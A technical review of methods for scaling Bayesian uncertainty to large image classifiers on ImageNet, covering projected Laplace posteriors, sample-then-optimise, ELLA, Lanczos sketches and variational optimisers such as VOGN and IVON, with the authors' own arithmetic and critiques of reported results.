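Last-layer methods keep almost every weight fixed, so they cannot represent uncertainty about the features that reach the last layer. A Swin transformer is a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024) treated all 28 million weights of a Swin transformer as uncertain, with correlations between every pair. The full covariance of the weights would take 3.1 petabytes to store (our arithmetic). They avoided building that matrix by drawing samples from the Gaussian posterior using only products with the Jacobian. Each finished sample takes 0.11 GB, as much as the network itself.

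### Why Gaussian posteriors underfit

The usual Gaussian approximations often underfit the training data so badly that test results also get worse. When *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* applied a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the test NLL rose from 0.936 to 1.449. Tuning the prior made the NLL slightly worse. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, saw the same failure with a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, where the NLL rose from 0.252 to 0.843 with a diagonal covariance and to 1.174 with Kronecker factors. They could not explain the failure.

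Miani and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the posterior. When a network has more weights than its training data can determine, many weight settings fit the data equally well, and these settings form a surface in weight space. If the labels contain little noise, the true posterior is wide along this surface and very thin across it. A diagonal Gaussian cannot take that shape because its axes line up with the individual weights.

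Suppose a model's output is the sum of its 1,000 weights. The prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, and one training example measures the sum with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. In the exact posterior, each weight still has a standard deviation of about 1, but the errors cancel in the sum, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The diagonal Laplace approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1 and treats the weights as independent, so their errors don't cancel and the sum has a standard deviation of 3.1 (our arithmetic). The approximation is ten times too narrow for the individual weights and thirty times too wide for the prediction. Kronecker factors can go wrong in the same way, since they ignore correlations between layers.

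### Moving the weights without moving the training predictions

Under the straight-line approximation of the network, changing the weights by v changes the outputs for training image n by Jₙv. The change leaves every training prediction as it was if Jₙv = 0 for all n. The directions that satisfy this condition make up the null space of the training Jacobians, and they are also the directions in which the GGN has no curvature. The projected posterior of Miani and colleagues allows only these directions:

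θ = θ* + Πε, with ε drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/λ

Here Π is the matrix that removes from ε every component that would change a training prediction. In the example with 1,000 weights, Π subtracts the average of the 1,000 random numbers from each of them. The sum of the weights is then unchanged, while each weight still varies with a standard deviation of about 1.

All samples give the same predictions on the training images, so the averaged prediction there equals the point estimate and the linearised network cannot underfit. Predictions can differ on another image if its Jacobian contains a direction outside the span of the training Jacobians. The variance across samples is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

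The argument assumes noise-free labels. If annotators disagree about a photograph, the model's prediction for it should keep some uncertainty, but the projected posterior gives it none. Miani and colleagues limit their claim to low-noise data and leave noisy data as an open problem.

A more basic difficulty on ImageNet is the number of conditions. With 1.28 million training images and 1,000 outputs per image, 1.28 billion outputs have to stay fixed, but the Swin transformer has only 28 million weights. Up to 28 million of these conditions can be independent, and if that many are, no allowed change to the weights alters any prediction. The samples would then all behave like the point estimate, even on unfamiliar images. Miani and colleagues simplify their complexity formulas by assuming far more weights than training outputs, but ImageNet has 46 times as many training outputs as the model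 has weights (our arithmetic).

The remaining setting is λ, which fixes the size of the permitted changes. Miani and colleagues choose the value that maximises the Laplace estimate of p(D), and for this posterior the maximum has a formula:

λ = r / ‖θ*‖²

where r is the number of weight directions that the training data determine. They print this ratio upside down, but setting the derivative in their own proof to zero gives the version above. The number r needs no matrix either. Projecting a few random vectors and measuring how much of their length survives gives an estimate of it.

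### Projecting one batch at a time

Computing Π directly means inverting a matrix with 1.28 billion rows, one for each training output. Miani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training set into batches. The GGN is a sum of one matrix per batch, and none of these matrices has negative curvature. The sum is therefore flat in a direction only if every term is flat in that direction, so the null space of the whole training set is the intersection of the null spaces of the batches.

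John von Neumann showed in the 1940s how to project a vector onto such an intersection. One projects it onto each subspace in turn and repeats the cycle until the vector stops changing. For batch b, with stacked Jacobian J_b, one projection replaces v by

v − J_bᵀ (J_b J_bᵀ)⁻¹ J_b v

The computer evaluates this from right to left:

1. It computes J_b v, the change that v would cause in the outputs of the batch. This takes about as much work as a forward run.
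2. It multiplies the result by the small inverse matrix, which it has computed and stored beforehand.
3. It runs backwards through the network once to turn the result into a change of the weights, and subtracts that change from v.

The method never holds J_b in memory, so apart from the stored inverses, it needs about as much memory as ordinary training. One sweep over all batches takes about as long as one epoch of training.

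The number of sweeps needed depends on the angles between the gradients of different batches. For example, with three weights and two training images whose gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), only changes to the third weight affect neither image. Starting from v = (1, 1, 1), one sweep gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1) and the next gives (−0.25, 0.25, 1). Each sweep multiplies the unwanted part, the first two entries, by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.5 here because they are 45 degrees apart. At 10 degrees the factor is 0.97, and 63% of the unwanted part would be left after 15 sweeps (our arithmetic).

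Images of the same class may well have similar gradients, so convergence could be slow on ImageNet. Miani and colleagues used 1,000 iterations on the small datasets and 15 on ImageNet.

### What has to be stored

The inverse for a batch of B images is a BC × BC matrix, so the inverses for all N/B batches hold N·B·C² numbers. For ImageNet, one image per batch needs the least storage, at 1.28 trillion numbers or 5.1 TB. The batches of 16 that Miani and colleagues used would need 82 TB (our arithmetic). Recomputing each inverse when needed would avoid this storage, but building the matrix takes 1,000 backward passes per image, which also rules out computing the exact GGN.

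For problems with many outputs, the loss-projected posterior weakens the condition by preserving only each training image's loss instead of all 1,000 of its outputs. Each image contributes a single row, the gradient of its loss, so the inverse for a batch of B images is a B × B matrix. For P parameters and N training images, the method stores P + N·B numbers. With the Swin transformer and batches of 16, this means 0.11 GB for the vector of P numbers and 0.08 GB for all the inverses. Building the inverse for a batch also requires 16 separate gradients, which temporarily take up another 1.8 GB (our arithmetic).

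This version also removes the shortage of free directions. With 1.28 million conditions on 28 million weights, at least 26.7 million directions remain.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee, because the loss stays nearly constant only for small changes. Suppose a network gives a training image probabilities of 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 and 0.1 for two others. Raising the second logit by one unit for every two units taken off the third leaves the loss unchanged to first order. If the second logit rises by 0.1, the correct class keeps a probability of 0.698. If it rises by 1, the correct class falls to 0.56 and the second class rises to 0.43 (our arithmetic).

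In the linearised network, such a step moves the outputs along a straight line on which the loss starts with zero slope. The loss is convex in the outputs, so it cannot fall along that line. Every sample therefore gives each training label at most the probability that the point estimate gave it, and so does the average over samples.

On four small datasets, the exact projected posterior had almost exactly the same accuracy and NLL as the point estimate, and the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The posterior did improve the detection of unfamiliar images. For example, AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.836 when a CIFAR-10 network had to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

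The loss-projected posterior did change the results, mostly for the worse. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.5% and NLL rose from 0.422 to 2.643, which is worse than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability. On MNIST, NLL rose from 0.080 to 1.225, while on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it barely changed. The version published the following year, Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2025), repeats the claim that the Bayesian prediction does not underfit, but that claim applies to the exact posterior, and the ImageNet experiment used the loss-projected one.

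### The result on ImageNet

Miani and colleagues took a trained Swin transformer, drew five samples from the loss-projected posterior and averaged their predictions. By our arithmetic, drawing five samples at 15 sweeps each takes about as much computation as 75 epochs of training. The test for unfamiliar images used Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

| | Point estimate | Loss-projected posterior |
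|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| Average confidence | 0.626 | 0.618 |
| NLL | 1.358 | 1.427 |
| ECE | 0.136 | 0.107 |
| Brier score | 0.407 | 0.394 |
| AUROC, Places365 | 0.751 | 0.756 |

The Brier score improved while NLL got worse. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It has an upper limit for each image, whereas NLL grows without limit as the probability of the right class approaches zero, so the two can move in opposite directions. A plausible explanation is that the posterior made predictions slightly better on many images and much worse on a few.

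Whether the lower ECE justifies losing a point of accuracy depends on what kind of error the method removed. The original network was underconfident, with 72.6% accuracy and an average confidence of 62.6%, a gap of 0.100. The Bayesian treatment lowered accuracy and confidence together, so the gap only fell to 0.098.

ECE can never be smaller than this average gap. Average underconfidence therefore accounted for 0.100 of the original ECE of 0.136, and errors that cancel out across the confidence groups accounted for the other 0.036. The posterior cut the second part to 0.009 but barely changed the average underconfidence (our arithmetic). A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence of all predictions and remove much of this underconfidence, with no loss of accuracy and almost no computation. Miani and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaled network in the comparison.

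The paper's explanation of why the loss-projected posterior improves calibration does not fit this network. It uses the example of a classifier that is always 100% confident and right 80% of the time. The samples keep the probability of the true class fixed and change the others, so confidence stays high on correct answers and drops on wrong ones. This works for an overconfident model, and only on training images, because the projection cannot use test labels.

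The gain in AUROC is only 0.005 and comes from a single run with no measure of variation, so it is too small to rely on. The base network is also weak for its size. Deng and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-50 that has slightly fewer weights. A small calibration gain on this Swin transformer is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on a better-trained one.

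The experiment shows that hardware able to train the network can also sample a posterior with correlations between all 28 million weights. Hauberg has since become cautious about the approach. *Bayesian deep learning*, lecture slides from August 2026 for a PhD school at the Technical University of Denmark, presents the Swin result as an improvement in out-of-distribution detection. Near the end, Hauberg adds, "we currently do not recommend our own stuff", and warns the students that the problem is hard.

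### Turning sampling into an optimisation problem

*Sampling-based inference* avoids the covariance matrix in another way and keeps the ordinary Laplace posterior, including its variance on the training images. It relies on a method called sample-then-optimise. One draws random noise eₙ for each training image and a random weight vector z₀ from the prior, and then finds the z that minimises

½ Σₙ (Jₙz − eₙ)ᵀ Λₙ (Jₙz − eₙ) + (λ/2) ‖z − z₀‖²

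The minimiser is an exact random draw from the Gaussian with covariance (G + λI)⁻¹. For example, suppose a model has one weight with a prior variance of 1, and 16 training images, each with a Jacobian of 1 and noise of variance 1. The minimiser is then the sum of the 16 noise values and z₀, divided by 17. Its variance is 17/17², or 1/17, which is exactly the posterior variance.

Gradient descent on small batches can solve this problem using only Jacobian products, but fitting pure noise makes the gradients erratic. Moving the noise into the second term, whose gradient can be computed exactly at every step, steadies the gradients without changing the minimum. On MNIST, this version gave more accurate samples even with batches one-sixteenth the size.

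The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 and 90 samples, which take up 9.2 GB by our calculation. Choosing λ took the most computing time. Each round of the search took about 26 hours on a TPU-v3, a Google chip for machine learning, and the computing budget allowed six rounds, about 156 hours in total. After six rounds λ had fallen to 114 and was still falling, so the researchers also tried 11.4.

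NLL improved from 0.936 for the point estimate to 0.924 with the first value and 0.917 with the second. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.815, an improvement six to ten times as large. All these results come from a single run.

The posterior did better on a test of joint predictions. The researchers drew 40 times with repetition from five images and scored the joint probability that the model gave to all 40 labels. A point estimate predicts each repeat independently, so its total loss is 40 × 0.936, or about 37.4. A set of sampled networks can do better because the networks that got an image right the first time count for more when it comes up again.

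The ensemble's loss was 26.9. The sampled posterior had a loss of 29.8 with λ at 114 and 22.0 with λ at 11.4, so it beat the ensemble only with the hand-lowered λ. Joint predictions matter when a system has to decide which data to collect next, and an ordinary calibration score does not measure them.

### Twenty directions instead of all of them

Deng and colleagues reported that every Laplace variant they tried from the standard software library either ran out of memory on ImageNet or took very long to fit. Their alternative, ELLA, keeps the linearised Laplace approximation but represents it with only 20 directions in weight space.

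To find its 20 directions, ELLA picks 2,000 random pairs of a training image and a class and computes the gradient of the network's output for each pair. It compares all pairs of gradients in a 2,000-by-2,000 table and extracts the 20 strongest patterns, a technique known as the Nyström method. Storing the 2,000 gradients of a ViT-B would take about 690 GB, so ELLA recomputes them as needed and keeps only the 20 resulting directions, which take about 7 GB (our arithmetic). One pass over the training images then fills a 20-by-20 matrix, which is easy to invert. Each prediction takes 20 forward passes, each of which also computes the derivative along one direction.

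ELLA therefore keeps uncertainty in the directions that change the training outputs most, whereas the projected posterior keeps it in directions that don't change them at all. Deng and colleagues support their choice with a bound on the approximation error, but the bound is uninformative because it never falls below the prior variance, which the error cannot exceed anyway.

The measured results are better than the theory. The table compares them with those of the other two methods, with the point estimate's value to the left of each arrow. We calculated the memory figures ourselves.

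| | Network | Stored for prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-projected posterior | Swin, 28 million weights | 5 samples, 0.6 GB | 72.6% → 71.6% | 1.358 → 1.427 | 0.136 → 0.107 |
| Sample-then-optimise | ResNet-50 | 90 samples, 9.2 GB | not reported | 0.936 → 0.924 | not reported |
| ELLA | ResNet-50 | 20 directions, 2.0 GB | 76.2% → 76.2% | 0.962 → 0.948 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
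| ELLA | ViT-B | 20 directions, 7 GB | 81.5% → 81.6% | 0.700 → 0.695 | 0.039 → 0.022 |

ELLA roughly halved the calibration error without reducing accuracy, and did the same for smaller ResNets. Some of this gain probably comes from tuning. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues found that the posterior becomes too narrow as ELLA uses more training images, and that NLL falls and then rises. They therefore track NLL on held-out images and stop adding training images when it starts to rise. Stopping early leaves a wider covariance and lowers confidence, so the stopping point acts much like a temperature fitted on the held-out images. Their ImageNet comparison does not include a temperature-scaled network either.

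### Lanczos methods

Another group of methods computes the directions of highest curvature in the GGN and treats all others as unconstrained. The Lanczos algorithm finds these directions by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the GGN, which requires Jacobian products but no stored matrix. In exact arithmetic, it would need to store only its last three vectors. But rounding errors make later vectors lose their orthogonality to earlier ones, and the usual fix is to store all k vectors and orthogonalize each new one against the rest. This takes k × P numbers. By our arithmetic, 300 directions take 34 GB for the Swin transformer and 104 GB for ViT-B/16, and the latter is more than the largest A100 holds.

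Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, store far less by compressing each vector as soon as the algorithm produces it. They flip the signs of random entries, apply a Fourier transform and keep a random subset of the result. They proved that correcting the compressed vectors at the end gives nearly the same result as correcting the full ones. Memory use then depends mainly on the number of directions and the accuracy wanted, and only logarithmically on the number of weights.

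The output is an uncertainty score for each image. The score can flag unfamiliar images, but it does not change the predicted probabilities, so it cannot improve their calibration.

On ImageNet, computing time is a problem as well as memory. Each Lanczos step needs a product with the GGN over the whole training set, which takes about twice as much computation as a gradient. Three hundred steps would take as much computation as about 600 epochs, compared with 15 for one sample by alternating projections (our arithmetic). Using a subset of the images would reduce the computation but lose some accuracy.

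*Bayes without Underfitting* compared the two approaches directly on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, using a network with 3.9 million weights. The training data excluded bald people, people with glasses and people with moustaches, and the test was to detect these faces as unfamiliar. All methods had a memory budget of 300 numbers per weight. On the bald faces, the projected posterior scored an AUROC of 0.81, while the Lanczos version of the same posterior and the sketched method both scored 0.80. An ensemble of ten networks scored 0.71, and a diagonal Laplace approximation 0.54. Keeping the correlations between weights clearly improved detection here, but the way of computing them made almost no difference.

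### Training the posterior instead of adding it afterwards

All the methods so far start from a trained network. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) trains the posterior's mean and variances together. Its Gaussian has one variance for the directions that leave the training losses unchanged and another for the directions that change them, so it needs only two parameters beyond the network's weights. Unlike the projected posterior, it allows some uncertainty on the training data.

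Training maximises the usual objective of variational inference, which rewards fitting the data and penalises distance from the prior. Every training step changes the weights, and therefore the null space. Projecting a new random vector over the full training set at every step would be far too slow. Fadel and colleagues instead keep one vector from step to step, mix in a little fresh noise each time and project the result using only the current batch. In their tests, training did poorly without the fresh noise because the sample then changed only once per epoch.

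Each projection solves a small system of equations in ten iterations, and each iteration takes a backward pass. The VIKING paper estimates that 50 epochs of its method correspond to about 300 epochs of a simple Markov chain method. It also reports that the penalty term overwhelms the data when the network is large, so its main image experiments scale the term down by a factor of between 10,000 and a million. The result is then no longer the posterior that Bayes' theorem defines for the stated prior, although many variational methods also scale this term down.

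The largest classifier in the VIKING experiments was a ResNet-34 with 21.7 million weights, trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. VIKING classified 88.7% of the test images correctly with an NLL of 0.403, compared with 85.2% and 0.481 for ordinary training. IVON, a variational method that has been used to train on all of ImageNet, reached 87.6% and 0.656. Because Imagenette has few classes and only a small fraction of ImageNet's images, it leaves far more weights undetermined than ImageNet does, and VIKING exploits this.

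## Training a variational posterior on ImageNet from scratch

VIKING uses only two variances, but it has to solve a system of equations at every training step to determine where each one applies. Ordinary variational inference gives every weight its own variance and ignores correlations, so it doesn't need to solve that system. For years this simpler method also failed on ImageNet. The optimisers VOGN and later IVON got it working by copying most of Adam's update rule.

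### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the true posterior. The usual family is the mean-field Gaussian, which has a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each weight. Calling this distribution q(θ), training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the log probability of the training labels, averaged over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p(θ). The ELBO equals log p(D) minus the divergence between q and the true posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior and does not require computing p(D).

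The KL term has a formula when both distributions are Gaussian, but the average over q does not. Training estimates it by sampling. For each batch the computer draws a random number ε for every weight from a standard Gaussian, sets

θ = m + σ · ε

and runs the network forwards and backwards with θ. Because θ is a simple function of m and σ, the gradient with respect to θ also yields gradients for both.

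Setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to σ² to zero shows what the best width looks like:

σ² = 1 / (N · h + λ)

Here h is the curvature of the loss per training image in the direction of that weight, averaged over q, and 1/λ is the prior variance. The diagonal Laplace approximation uses nearly the same formula, but measures the curvature at the point estimate after training. Variational inference averages the curvature over q during training, and the width of q affects where its mean settles. For a loss with curvature c in one weight, noise with standard deviation σ adds ½cσ² to the average loss. With σ = 0.1 this is 0.02 for a curvature of 4 and 2 for a curvature of 400 (our arithmetic), so training avoids regions of high curvature. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect and reports that experiments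 on ResNets and vision transformers closely matched the theory.

A lack of memory does not explain the failures on ImageNet. For ViT-B/16, the means, widths and optimiser state take 2.8 GB and the sampled weights add only 0.35 GB (our arithmetic), which fits on any GPU that can train the network.

### Why the direct approach stalled

One cause is probably the size of the KL term. Suppose the posterior of every weight is centred on the prior mean and half as wide as the prior. The KL term is then 0.32 per weight, in the same natural-log units as the loss, or 8.1 million for ResNet-50. A network that guesses uniformly among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9 per image, or 8.8 million over the training set, so learning the labels can reduce the loss by at most that much. For ViT-B/16 the KL term would be 28 million, about three times the largest possible reduction (our arithmetic). The ELBO can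 therefore be higher when most weights stay as vague as the prior than when the network fits the images.

The gradients are also noisier than in ordinary training. If all the images in a batch share one draw of the weights, a larger batch doesn't average out the noise from that draw.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty methods on damaged and unfamiliar data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found variational inference promising on MNIST and CIFAR but "difficult to get to work on larger datasets such as ImageNet". On MNIST, it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but beat every other method by a wide margin when the images were strongly rotated or shifted. To make it work on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, they had to treat only one layer in each residual branch as uncertain, remove batch normalisation, change the activation function, learn the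 prior widths from the data and tune the initialisation carefully. It did so badly on a dataset of 37 million advertising records that they left it out of the plots.

Restricting variational inference to the last layer was easier, but this version did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted images. On MNIST, full variational inference had looked best on such images.

In the same month, *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) reported similar trouble with Bayes by Backprop, which trains m and σ directly by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, the method took 800 epochs to train a small convolutional network to 64.6% accuracy, while Adam reached 67.7% in 210. Osawa and colleagues could not train any of their larger networks with Bayes by Backprop.

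### VOGN: natural gradients and 128 GPUs

Osawa and colleagues succeeded with another optimiser, Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN). It follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution q instead of how much it changes the numbers m and σ. For a mean-field Gaussian this gives an update close to Adam's. Write ĝ for the average gradient of the batch, α for the learning rate and δ for λ/N. Leaving out momentum, the two rules are:

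Adam: m ← m − α (ĝ + δm) / (√s + a small constant)

VOGN: m ← m − α (ĝ + δm) / (s + δ)

Adam and VOGN both keep a running average s with one entry per weight. Adam uses s only to scale its steps. VOGN also uses it to set the posterior width, σ² = 1/(N(s + δ)), which is the formula for the best width with s in place of h.

Adam computes s by averaging the gradients over the batch and then squaring the result, whereas VOGN squares each image's gradient and then averages. If two images have gradients of +1 and −1, Adam's value is 0 and VOGN's is 1. Near a minimum the gradients of different images largely cancel, so with a batch of 4,096 images Adam's value can be thousands of times smaller than VOGN's, and a posterior built from it would be far too wide.

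VOGN is slow because it squares each image's gradient separately. By our arithmetic, storing the gradients of 32 images would take 1.5 GB even for the ResNet-18 that Osawa and colleagues trained. They avoided most of this storage by computing the squares layer by layer, but the extra computation remained, and VOGN took two to five times as long as Adam.

Several adjustments kept training stable:

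- They multiplied the KL term by a factor τ that rose from a small value such as 0.1 to 1 during training.
- They added a damping constant to s, which stops both the noise and the steps from becoming too large.
- Each GPU drew its own weights, so one step averaged over many draws.
- Because random crops and flips create new versions of each image, they counted ImageNet as five times its real size.

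The last of these makes the Gaussian up to 2.2 times narrower than using the real number of images would (our arithmetic). Osawa and colleagues found it improved results, but say the reason needs further theoretical work. They kept no uncertainty over the batch-normalisation weights.

The ImageNet run used batches of 4,096 images on 128 Nvidia P100 GPUs. OGN in the table is VOGN without the weight noise. Noisy K-FAC is a variational method that uses a Kronecker-factored covariance instead of a diagonal one.

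| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | NLL | ECE | Epochs | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 82.6% | 67.8% | 1.38 | 0.067 | 90 | 44 |
| Adam | 81.0% | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.064 | 90 | 44 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.0% | 65.6% | 1.43 | 0.012 | 90 | 46 |
| OGN | 85.3% | 65.8% | 1.60 | 0.128 | 90 | 63 |
| VOGN | 73.9% | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 | 90 | 76 |
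| Noisy K-FAC | 72.3% | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 | 60 | 179 |

Training with VOGN took 1.9 hours, or about 243 GPU-hours, compared with 141 GPU-hours for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each epoch took 32 seconds longer, about 19 for computing the separate gradients and 13 for sampling (our arithmetic).

VOGN and OGN use the same curvature estimate, so comparing them isolates the effect of the noise. Adding noise lowered ECE from 0.128 to 0.029 and NLL from 1.60 to 1.37. Compared with SGD, VOGN more than halved ECE, but its NLL was only 0.01 better and its accuracy was 0.4 points lower. The experiment did not include a temperature-scaled SGD network, which might have closed the ECE gap with almost no extra computation. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE, but it lowered accuracy by two points, and Osawa and colleagues remark that it needed an excessively tuned dropout rate.

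By 2021, ImageNet comparisons routinely included variational inference. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) has it among the twelve ImageNet methods in its code library, along with dropout, SNGP and ensembles.

### IVON: curvature from one ordinary gradient

VOGN still needed a gradient for every image. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed that requirement with Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). The method estimates the curvature from the single batch gradient that ordinary training computes anyway, using the fact that this gradient comes from randomly shifted weights. For each batch, IVON works as follows:

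1. It computes σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)) from the stored curvature h and draws θ = m + σε.
2. It runs the network forwards and backwards once at θ, which gives the batch gradient ĝ.
3. It forms a curvature estimate for every weight, ĥ = ĝ · (θ − m) / σ².
4. It updates a running average of the gradients, as Adam does, and a running average h of the curvature estimates.
5. It moves the mean by −α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where ḡ is the averaged gradient with Adam's correction for the first few steps.

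The estimate in step 3 works because a gradient that increases with the weight indicates positive curvature. For example, let a single weight have the loss 2θ², whose curvature is 4 everywhere, with m = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the noise moves the weight to 1.1, the gradient is 4.4 and the estimate is 4.4 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 44. If the noise moves it to 0.9, the gradient is 3.6 and the estimate is 3.6 × (−0.1) / 0.01 = −36. The average of the two estimates is 4 (our arithmetic). With Gaussian noise and any smooth loss, the estimate equals, on average, the curvature averaged over q, which is the h in the formula for the best width.

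Single estimates are thus very noisy and often negative, and a negative h + δ would mean a negative variance. Heavy averaging reduces the noise. To guarantee a positive variance, IVON adds a correction to the running average. With r for the small weight given to each new estimate, the update is

h ← h + r(ĥ − h) + ½ r²(ĥ − h)² / (h + δ)

The update multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2, where x = r(ĥ − h)/(h + δ). This factor is always at least one half, so the variance stays positive however inaccurate an estimate is (our derivation).

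IVON's array h takes the place of Adam's running average of squared gradients and uses the same amount of memory, but it holds an estimate of the second derivative. The common summary of IVON, that Adam already stores the variance, is therefore accurate only about the memory required. Shen and colleagues also tried Adam-style squared gradients, which did worse.

IVON stores four numbers per weight, as Adam does, and computes the width from h instead of storing it. While the network runs at the shifted weights, the optimiser must also store the shift, which makes five numbers. For ViT-B/16 that is 1.7 GB instead of Adam's 1.4 GB (our arithmetic). The layers' intermediate results take the same space as with Adam.

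The added computing time is also small, because drawing one random number per weight at each step takes little time compared with a forward pass. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports an overhead of about 1%, and *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) attributes the overhead mainly to how the software draws the samples.

Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch with IVON and averaged the predictions of 64 weight samples per image. Across their large networks, including the language model GPT-2, they report that IVON consistently matched or outperformed Adam, gave better predictive uncertainty and needed nearly the same computing resources for training. Adam is a weaker baseline than SGD for a ResNet, however, and trailed it by 1.4 points in the VOGN experiment.

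Prediction requires a separate run of the network for each weight sample. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion operations per image, so 64 samples need about 260 billion (our arithmetic). Running the network once with the mean weights takes only as much computation as an ordinary network, but it does not provide the spread between samples.

That shortcut may keep much of the benefit. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) tested how well networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, recognised handwritten characters as unfamiliar. AUROC was 0.674 for SGD, 0.796 for IVON's mean weights alone and 0.820 for IVON with sampling. On this small problem, more than four fifths of the gain came from training with noise, and the rest came from sampling at prediction time.

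### What the noise does to the labels

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*, offer an explanation of how training with noisy weights changes the mean weights. They show that it matches ordinary training with altered labels, exactly for logistic regression and approximately for neural networks. The change to an image's label is the probability predicted with the mean weights minus the average probability over q. This change is small for images that the network classifies with near certainty and larger for ambiguous or unusual ones.

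Suppose the mean weights give an output of 2 for "cat", a probability of 0.881, and the output varies across q with a standard deviation of 1. The average probability is then 0.845. If the picture is wrongly labelled "not cat", training acts as if the label were 0.036 instead of 0, which slightly reduces the wrong label's effect. If the label is "cat", training acts as if it were 1.036 instead of 1 (our arithmetic), whereas ordinary label smoothing would lower it.

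So the effect protects against wrong labels more directly than it reduces overconfidence on correct ones. This fits the experiments, in which IVON beat ordinary label smoothing by up to 9 points of accuracy when labels were swapped between pairs of classes, and by around 50 points in some cases where the label errors depended on the image.

### What a diagonal posterior gives up

A mean-field posterior cannot be wide in the weight directions that leave predictions unchanged and narrow in the others, which is the same flaw that makes diagonal Laplace approximations underfit. Training on the ELBO tends to make the posterior too narrow, because samples that fit the data badly raise the loss. The narrow posterior excludes those samples, but also many harmless changes to the weights.

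Fadel and colleagues tested the consequence by fitting the same small network to ten points on a sine curve with IVON and with VIKING. A useful posterior should give more uncertainty beyond the last data point than between points. IVON fitted the curve well, but its samples were "uninformative with respect to uncertainties". VIKING's spread grew near the edge of the data and beyond it.

They also found that the variances IVON learned on CIFAR-10 were nearly identical for all weights. This may be because h is much smaller than δ for most weights, which by the width formula makes σ² close to the prior variance, 1/(Nδ) = 1/λ. In that case, the method adds almost the same amount of noise to every weight and has learned little about which weights the data determine.

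IVON did better on their image tests than this suggests, though its results were uneven. On Imagenette it had the lowest average ECE, at 0.069 against 0.077 for VIKING and 0.084 for ordinary training, but the variation across its three runs was larger than its lead over VIKING. On CIFAR-10 it was underconfident, with 83.5% accuracy at an average confidence of 76.3%, and its NLL of 0.817 was well above the 0.536 of ordinary training. For the same pairing of Fashion-MNIST with handwritten characters, Fadel and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.739 for IVON, 0.830 for VIKING and 0.659 for ordinary training. IVON reached 0.820 in the *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan* comparison, which shows how much its results depend on the network and the tuning.

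Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, found that IVON gave better calibration than any method previously tried on their task. The trained model recognised optical pictures of galaxies as unfamiliar, but not radio images from a telescope with a different resolution and sensitivity, which is the harder and more realistic case. Predictions also still improved when they made the posterior narrower than Bayes' theorem prescribes, which is known as the cold posterior effect.

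IVON can be unstable on very small networks. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, tested IVON on a network of 83 weights with 200 training points. Even with the best settings from an exhaustive search, IVON diverged for 14 of 20 random seeds. In the one run shown in detail that did not diverge, it extrapolated better than DMA. This problem is too small to be strong evidence about ImageNet, but the result suggests that replacing Adam with IVON can require new tuning.

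*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) restores some correlations between weights by writing a layer's weight matrix W as a product ABᵀ of two thin matrices and learning distributions over A and B. Weights that share a row of A or B then vary together. For the largest layers of ViT-B/16, with 769 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a mean-field posterior needs 4.7 million numbers, while this method needs 123,000 if A and B have 16 columns (our arithmetic). But every sampled W then has rank 16 or less, which restricts what the layer can compute.

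### Vision transformers

Most variational results for vision transformers start from a pretrained network. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* fits a diagonal Gaussian to all 305 million weights of ViT-L/32, but centres the prior on downloaded weights because training a network of that size from scratch is very difficult. It uses small datasets of pets, flowers, aircraft and textures. This choice of prior also eases the KL problem, since the means start at the prior's centre and need not move far.

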